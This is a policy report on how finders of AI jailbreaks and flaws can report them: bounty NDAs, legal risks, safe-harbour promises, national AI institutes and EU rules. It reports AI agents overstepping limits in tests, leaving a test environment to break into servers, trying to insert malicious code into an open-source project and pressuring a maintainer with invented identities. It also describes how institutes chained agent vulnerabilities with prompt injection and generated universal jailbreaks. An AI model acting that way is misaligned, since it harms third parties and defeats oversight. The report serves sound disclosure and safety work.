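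OpenAI's reporting routes have also changed since August 2025. The study classed OpenAI among companies that kept AI issues out of their main programme and offered another route for them. In March 2026, the company opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private bounties. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. A finder with evidence of sycophancy would struggle to identify such a step.

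### Current terms at the largest developers

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological-misuse bounty into a permanent private programme. It pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The July announcement doesn't describe the NDA's terms, but the NDA for the previous version of the programme covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Neither page mentions an exception for disclosure to governments or other developers.

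Anthropic pays up to $35,000 and is more explicit about secrecy. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allows participants to reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. The rule has no stated exception for disclosure to a government.

It isn't clear how this rule applies to a jailbreak that also works on another company's model. The participant could argue that the weakness in the other model is a separate finding, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the position legally ambiguous. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, asks finders to report separately to every affected AI company. Anthropic evidently sees the value of telling competitors, and could remove the ambiguity by adding the same request to its bounty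 NDA.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, after the US government had temporarily restricted its model Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Participants are not paid, but they may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

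In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. A report to Anthropic can therefore reach the US government without the finder's involvement. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, so the finder can't assume that it passed on any particular report.

How a company grades jailbreaks therefore affects more than the size of the reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade their own failures against private rubrics and have a reason to understate their severity. They welcome Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Reviewers can raise the resulting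 level but can't lower it.

Because the scale is published, a finder can dispute a grade. But the scale may work against careful finders, because a technique scores zero for how easily someone could obtain it if a trusted finder has kept it confidential. Discretion can therefore lower a report's severity. This makes sense as a measure of current risk, but it gives finders an odd incentive, and they should point out if others could easily discover the same technique.

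Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty but invites people to report them by email. In the bounty's rules, it asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until it gives written permission. On a plain reading, a government is a third party. It is unclear whether the rule binds someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are outside the programme. If it doesn't, the programme's legal promises may not protect that person either.

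Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which in January 2026 also offered a public form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, although offering a form does not amount to promising legal protection.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to the email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. If a programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, its confidentiality rules probably don't either, so the finder is freer to contact a government.

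| Channel | Jailbreaks it takes | NDA | May the finder tell a government? | May the finder tell another developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biological bounty | Universal, biological | Yes | No published exception | No published exception |
| Anthropic biological bounty | Universal, biological | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear without consent |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber, launched for Fable 5 | No | No specific rule found in the published descriptions; public disclosure needs agreed timing | Yes |
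| Anthropic general security bounty | None, but takes them by email | None stated | Only after written confirmation, if the rule applies | Yes, for similar flaws in that developer's service |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI programmes | None | Not applicable | Programme rules probably don't apply | Programme rules probably don't apply |

Before signing an NDA, a finder should ask the company in writing whether it allows a confidential report to a named body, such as AISI or CAISI, and to other affected developers. Someone who already has a working jailbreak should settle this before applying, while they can still decline the terms.

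### The dispute over NDAs

There is a reasonable case for requiring an NDA. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of the model for testing, along with the harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get it to answer. It needs some way to stop them from circulating the questions or publishing a working attack before the company has blocked it. An NDA also gives the company a legal remedy if someone does either, and without an NDA it might invite fewer outsiders to test.

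Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix and extends to people who could help. They think the present terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. The limited embargoes used in software security were less restrictive, because people who found flaws could still warn affected parties privately.

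Critics argue that strict NDAs drive away the testers companies most need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". On the discussion site Hacker News, a user with relevant expertise called signing an NDA in this area "a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many testers refuse to sign, but those who refuse may post their jailbreaks publicly instead.

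Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for notifying government institutions and for reporting a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

A fix may block one jailbreak and leave related ones open, and a published technique could help attackers find them. This is the strongest argument for longer secrecy. It justifies withholding the technique, which the proposal already allows, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to respond.

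The exception for governments needs tighter wording. A developer could reasonably refuse a clause that let participants send a weapons-related jailbreak to any government, but would have less reason to refuse one that named a few institutes able to receive it securely. Those institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities, so the added risk of a leak is small compared with the benefit of an independent assessment.

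The exception for other developers carries more commercial risk, because a competitor would learn of a weakness that the company might not have fixed. Anthropic has still accepted that risk for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it did so because of outside pressure after the government restricted Fable 5, rather than because cyber risks are less severe. Another reason may be that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the model, whereas people can often patch the software that a cyberattack exploits. This difference is a reason to handle prompts and outputs more strictly, but it does little to explain a ban on telling a government.

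### What the law exposes a finder to

The most likely legal problem is a breach of a model's terms of service. Testing whether the model will produce harmful material generally violates the developer's usage policy, even if the tester intends to report the result. The developer can close the tester's account, which may end the research, and could in principle sue for breach of contract.

Criminal law is a more remote risk for someone who only types prompts into their own account. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. The ruling helps a researcher who coaxes a bad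 answer from a chatbot much more than one who tricks an AI agent into opening another customer's files.

According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop companies from suing or states from applying their own laws. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing an AI model for bias or bad medical advice.

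Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith security research. The Act is hard to apply to a jailbreak, because the company has authorised the user's account but forbidden this use of it. A British researcher who plans to do anything beyond prompting a model through their own account should get written permission first.

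Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act can also be relevant, because it bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption covering tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it attributed their difficulties to platforms' control over accounts and access rather than to section 1201. The refusal suggests that ordinary prompting seldom breaks the rule, but it left researchers who need to circumvent technical measures without a specific exemption for such testing.

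### Promises of safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise matters because researchers who lose access can't continue testing, even if they are protected from lawsuits.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, called for safe harbour alongside standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a shared system for sending one report to everyone affected. A promise not to sue protects people who find flaws, and the other measures would give them somewhere to send a report.

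Some companies have since offered researchers partial legal protection. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI in the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% included some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. But a safe harbour usually covers only research that follows the policy, and the policy may exclude jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, as judged solely by Anthropic, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. The company welcomes jailbreak reports by email but does not clearly extend the promise to the people who send them.

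HackerOne introduced a standard pledge for AI research in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work. The exemptions address the terms-of-service problem directly, but the pledge covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A finder who tests a shop's chatbot built on another company's model may need permission from both companies.

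The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers stronger protection to a narrower group. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing and publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't normally use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code is voluntary, and someone who finds a jailbreak without such access can't rely on this promise.

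*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven American states. Four of the bills had become law, and none of the ten contained a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced model. That finding concerns people who use AI to test other systems, and is less relevant to people who test the AI itself. The bills also don't create new offences for researchers.

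The effect Disclose.io expects is indirect. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks, whether or not the person using the model has permission to access the target system. This gives developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from someone testing a client's network. Connecticut's law comes closest to avoiding this because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. Developers were refusing such requests before any of these bills, so it is hard to know how much the laws would increase refusals.

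### What the European standard requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and organisations that deploy AI systems to "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". The 96 companies in the Piao study with no reporting channel would fail this requirement.

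Two other provisions are useful to a finder. If a developer can't resolve a security threat, it must tell the organisations that run its system, and they must tell their users. A finder can cite this when a developer admits that a jailbreak has no fix but wants to keep it secret. The standard also recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system.

But the ETSI standard doesn't set a deadline for answering reports, require safe harbour or specify which flaws a policy must accept. Its definition of an adversarial attack, an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, is broad enough to include many jailbreaks, but a company could probably meet the requirement with a clear policy that excludes them. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. European standards aren't laws, though, and companies generally follow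 them voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators work under a direct agreement with the developer instead of using the public channels. They see more than an outsider can, and the developer normally checks what they publish. In 2025, the evaluator METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's publication review led to one material edit but did not change METR's conclusions. METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential.

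The edit was small, but it removed a comparison about how OpenAI had followed up on one of METR's recommendations. Readers learned that something was missing but lost evidence about the company's response to criticism. Confidentiality can hide such evidence even when the company doesn't change the evaluator's conclusions.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators deeper access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and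 ask them to delay publication.

These terms are more open than the bounty NDAs, because the evaluators can expect to publish something. How much they can publish depends on what the company may call confidential. A company can easily defend a power to remove trade secrets, but a power to remove anything unpublished could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns. The right to publish a redacted report also does not necessarily include the right to show a government the complete one. An evaluator should get that permission into the agreement before the work begins, because it will be harder to negotiate after a bad result.

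### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

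The researchers replied in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

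Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo. The public accounts don't settle who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something that company policy forbids. OpenAI could make its case easier to assess by describing the kind of information involved without revealing the information itself.

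The three researchers fear that the company's statements about their dismissal have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The statements could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. An employee who can't tell which message to METR led to Korbak's dismissal may decide not to send any messages at all. Companies that invite evaluators in should therefore give staff written rules on what they may share and name someone who can approve doubtful cases quickly. Staff should keep a record of those approvals. Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures to public authorities, but an employee shouldn't assume that it covers a conversation with a private evaluator.

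## What national AI institutes do with a finding

Outsiders who try to jailbreak a commercial model usually break its terms of service, but CAISI, the American institute, has agreements with leading developers that waive those terms. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, the agreements also give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI shares its results with the developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards. AISI, its British counterpart, tests models under similar voluntary arrangements.

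Both institutes can therefore report a weakness privately to people who expect to hear from them. It is much less clear what either would do with a report from a stranger.

### Mandates and powers

AISI, a research organisation inside the British government, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The prime minister merged that department with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

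Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could give it one. In September 2026, they write, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

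Anthropic kept one new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing that month, and AISI could do nothing to prevent it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that AISI can still find problems later, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. The gap was short, since AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models by 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

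CAISI's mandate comes from America's AI Action Plan, a policy document that a later president could rewrite without asking Congress. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump used the plan to assign CAISI to work with American developers against security risks. OpenAI has called for a federal framework that would strengthen CAISI and have the national government lead testing of the most advanced systems. Other parts of the US government can already compel developers to act, as they did when they temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5, but CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

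The two institutes also have different interests, so a finding may be more useful to one than the other. NIST lists CAISI's priorities as the adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A finding that a chatbot flatters people into stopping their medicine doesn't fit any of these well. It is closer to AISI's remit, because *Our Research Agenda* includes AI that manipulates or imperceptibly influences people, alongside cyberattacks, crime, dangerous science and systems that escape human control.

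### From test to fix

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had found in their systems. These accounts are among the most detailed public descriptions of how a government finding reaches a developer.

CAISI's best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to learn how the product worked. CAISI's team then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

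At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting these vulnerabilities. Its team then combined the vulnerabilities with a known type of attack that hijacks AI agents, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

A bug that looks harmless may be harmless only because of one other protection. A finder's report should name that protection so that the developer can check whether it holds.

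A fix within one business day is far quicker than any disclosure deadline in software security, but it is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak takes to fix. Part of the problem was in ordinary software, which OpenAI's engineers could correct on the company's own systems. They also heard about it from a team they already knew and trusted, while a stranger reporting the same two bugs would first have had to persuade somebody to read the report.

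AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met roughly once a week. To speed up the search, OpenAI provided unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also turned off the system that would normally have banned AISI's accounts.

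AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or further trained the classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers. OpenAI also tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks AISI had found. AISI judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

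That is good evidence that repeated testing helps. It doesn't show how quickly OpenAI fixed any particular weakness, because the company gives no dates for individual reports and describes the results of only "some" of them.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes. They tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic responded. The company patched vulnerabilities to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak. The government testers found another using an automated system they had built to turn weak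 jailbreaks into strong ones. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards at the time of publication.

Anthropic gives no repair times either. But its redesign shows why anyone who agrees to an embargo should ask whether the developer is promising to block one jailbreak or to fix the underlying weakness.

The institutes' unusual access also affects how to read their findings. As OpenAI acknowledges, a real attacker couldn't read its monitors' reasoning or avoid its bans, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder to find from outside. A jailbreak found through an ordinary account is better evidence of what an ordinary attacker can do. An independent researcher who used an ordinary account should say so in the report, since it may be their strongest evidence of how serious the finding is.

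### Who else learns of a finding

AISI shares its findings with others besides the developer. Its research agenda lists the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners as the main audiences for its results, and AISI also shares some of its work with other countries' institutes.

CAISI chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. According to NIST, its members include the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA). One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". The NSA's mission includes spying as well as defence, so this wording could cover uses other than fixing the vulnerability. NIST doesn't say whether the taskforce receives details of a vulnerability before the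 developer has fixed it. A finder who cares about this may want to ask before sharing anything.

The public learns much less. When the two companies published their accounts in September 2025, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* was a few paragraphs long and referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings. NIST did the same two weeks later. The companies therefore wrote the detailed public record of their own safeguards' failures.

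There are decent reasons for this. A developer knows what it changed and which details would help an attacker. It can also publish its account once the repair is complete, as OpenAI did for the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities, about two months after CAISI's work in July. But readers can't tell whether either company left out a serious weakness that it had failed to fix. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access also has a reason not to embarrass it. Nothing in the published record shows that AISI or CAISI has softened a finding for that reason, but outsiders have no way to check.

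AISI has since published more under its own name. In November 2025 it posted an assessment on its blog of how three Claude models behaved. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in April it posted an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. AISI is evidently willing to tell the public that strong safeguards can fail.

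AISI has also published results across many models at once. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although protections varied widely. The trend is encouraging, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which products have weak protections.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

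In July 2026 AISI had to disclose a failure of its own. It had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. This was standard practice, because AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to real harm.

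On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and no one stopped it for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test as it ran.

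AISI then told those affected before it told the public. It notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It is investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI and plans an independent review by METR, though AISI and METR had not settled the review's scope when AISI published.

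This follows the usual order of coordinated disclosure, even though AISI had no software vulnerability to patch after the incident. The private period gave other people time to clean up. AISI also covered both developers' models in one report, which avoided the confusion that followed Irregular's faulty tests.

In the report, AISI acknowledges its own mistakes. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, its faulty instructions implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But AISI found that some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions. It couldn't establish whether or when the agents had recognized that their targets were real.

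Four months earlier, AISI had published a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. The agents in July used the internet connection that AISI had given them, and none tried to break out. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

The public can learn more from this report on one bad week at AISI than from the September 2025 accounts of months of successful testing. It gives the number of runs, names the models, and identifies who heard about the problem before publication. Companies could publish the same kinds of details and still reasonably withhold the technique behind a jailbreak. However, AISI investigated itself, and METR's review will be more useful if METR can decide what to examine.

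### Advice on programmes for safeguard bypasses

The institutes' methods depend on a close relationship with a few developers. For everyone else, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's national cyber agency, have recommended that developers run their own programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, or jailbreaks. AISI's post *From bugs to bypasses*, dated 2 September 2025, is guidance for companies and doesn't commit either body to handling such reports.

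Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the NCSC and AISI started with the NCSC's existing toolkit for software vulnerabilities. They added the NCSC's research, AISI's experience of testing safeguards, and what AISI had learned from judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They considered both bounty and disclosure programmes.

They recommend three things, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*:

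- The programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before it invites outsiders in.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

A reference number would at least let a finder in Barton-Cooper's position show later that the company had received the report.

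The guidance also says that a developer should first have mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures, because otherwise it may mishandle the reports it receives. It warns that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

The condition makes sense for a bounty, which may attract hundreds of submissions of mixed quality. It is less convincing as a reason to have no reporting channel. People will find jailbreaks in a company's model whether or not the company is ready to hear about them. Even a small company can publish an email address, have a competent person read the messages, and build the rest of the process later.

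The post leaves open what would motivate people to take part, how developers should fix the weaknesses that participants find, and whether other parts of cybersecurity have useful methods to borrow. It also leaves open how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where somebody will use the model, how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models, and how open the programmes should be.

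Developers have since offered partial answers, such as Anthropic's draft severity scale and private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms for openness in their biological bounties, and a government body that had raised the question could now say which terms it considers reasonable. The principles that Infosecurity Magazine reports include neither a time limit for repairs nor a promise of legal protection, the two things a finder would most want.

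### Whether an outsider can report to an institute

An outsider who finds a dangerous jailbreak has good reason to want help from AISI or CAISI, which have staff who can confirm it in private and working contacts at the developers. Anthropic spoke to its government testers every day during critical phases of their joint work.

But neither institute describes receiving reports from strangers as part of its job. AISI describes its work as testing, advice and research, without promising confidentiality, a reply or credit to people who report flaws. In its research agenda, it invites possible collaborators to get in touch, but the invitation is to propose joint research. The sensible first step is to use the contact menu on AISI's website to ask whether it will accept a report and how to send one securely. That message should name the model and the general kind of harm, but leave out the prompts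 and the harmful outputs.

CAISI's documented routes are for organisations. NIST lists agreements with developers, evaluators and universities, and a consortium of more than 290 members. A researcher whose university belongs to the consortium could ask a colleague there for an introduction. CAISI has also asked the public for views on the security of AI agents and received about 400 submissions. Such consultations are unsuitable for reporting a working attack, because they are meant to gather general evidence and agencies normally publish the responses.

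Before sending details to either institute, a finder should get written answers to a few questions:

- Will the institute pass the report to the developer, and will it name the finder?
- Which other agencies or governments will see it?
- When will the finder get a reply, and will the institute say whether it reproduced the result?
- May the finder still publish on the date they gave the developer?

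The last answer matters because institutes have no published deadlines. A finder who agrees to wait for the government's assessment could end up under an embargo with no time limit.

National cyber agencies have more experience of taking reports from the public, but their forms may not fit an AI flaw. The NCSC's disclosure policy covers vulnerabilities in the agency's own websites and apps, such as a flaw that reveals private data, so a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot is outside its scope. People can submit reports anonymously through a web form, but the agency doesn't pay for them.

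The NCSC also works with outside experts through its Vulnerability Research Initiative. The Stack gives the initiative's email address as vri@ncsc.gov.uk and reports that the agency wants to hear from people who know about applying AI to vulnerability research, which means using AI to find bugs in software rather than finding flaws in AI. The team may be able to redirect a serious report, but it hasn't promised to. In the United States, someone who reports a flaw to a developer and gets no answer can turn to CERT/CC.

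Britain may create another reporting route. The government announced in October 2026 that it would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office says it will work out the details with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. Because the aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, the result is more likely to be a duty on those operators than a way for individuals to report jailbreaks.

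## Which AI regulators can receive a report, and what they can do

Most laws on AI incidents resemble the duty that Britain is considering for hospitals and utilities. They tell an organisation what it must report about itself, and they offer much less to a stranger who knows something the organisation hasn't reported. News coverage often describes all of this as "AI incident reporting", but it covers three different legal arrangements:

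- A developer's duty to report. The law orders a company to tell a public authority about certain incidents, usually by a deadline.
- An outsider's complaint. A member of the public may bring a concern to a regulator, which generally decides for itself how far to pursue it.
- An employee's protected disclosure. The law forbids an employer to punish a worker who reports certain dangers or breaches to certain people.

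An outside researcher can usually complain to a regulator, but employment protections won't help if the developer closes their account in response. An employee may have strong protection for reporting a danger even if the employer has no duty to report it.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If one company makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

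Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A flaw that could cause any of these, but hasn't yet, is outside the definition.

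Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty has little practical effect in December 2026, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as toys.

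The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models. Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

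Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice agree to submit these reports within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Outsiders can complain under Article 85, which is open to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim or an expert. Complaints go to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must take them into account in its work but has no deadline for a reply. A complaint about a general-purpose model may reach an authority that has no direct power over the model and would have to involve the AI Office. Companies that build products on such a model can complain to the AI Office directly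 under Article 89, but that right doesn't extend to a lone researcher.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This is the one mechanism in the Act that clearly applies before anyone is hurt. A finder can write to a panel member but has no right to make the panel consider the finding or issue an alert.

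In response to an alert, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers.

In November 2025, the Commission also opened a whistleblower channel to the AI Office for people with a professional connection to a general-purpose model developer. They can report suspected breaches anonymously and exchange messages with the AI Office through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they learned of the breach through their work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

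The directive covers contractors, self-employed workers and former staff as well as employees. It also shields protected reporters from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. A paid participant in a private bug bounty could plausibly argue that this protection overrides the company's NDA, but they would have to show that a bounty counts as work and that the jailbreak reveals a breach of law, not just a weak safeguard. They would need a lawyer's advice before relying on this argument.

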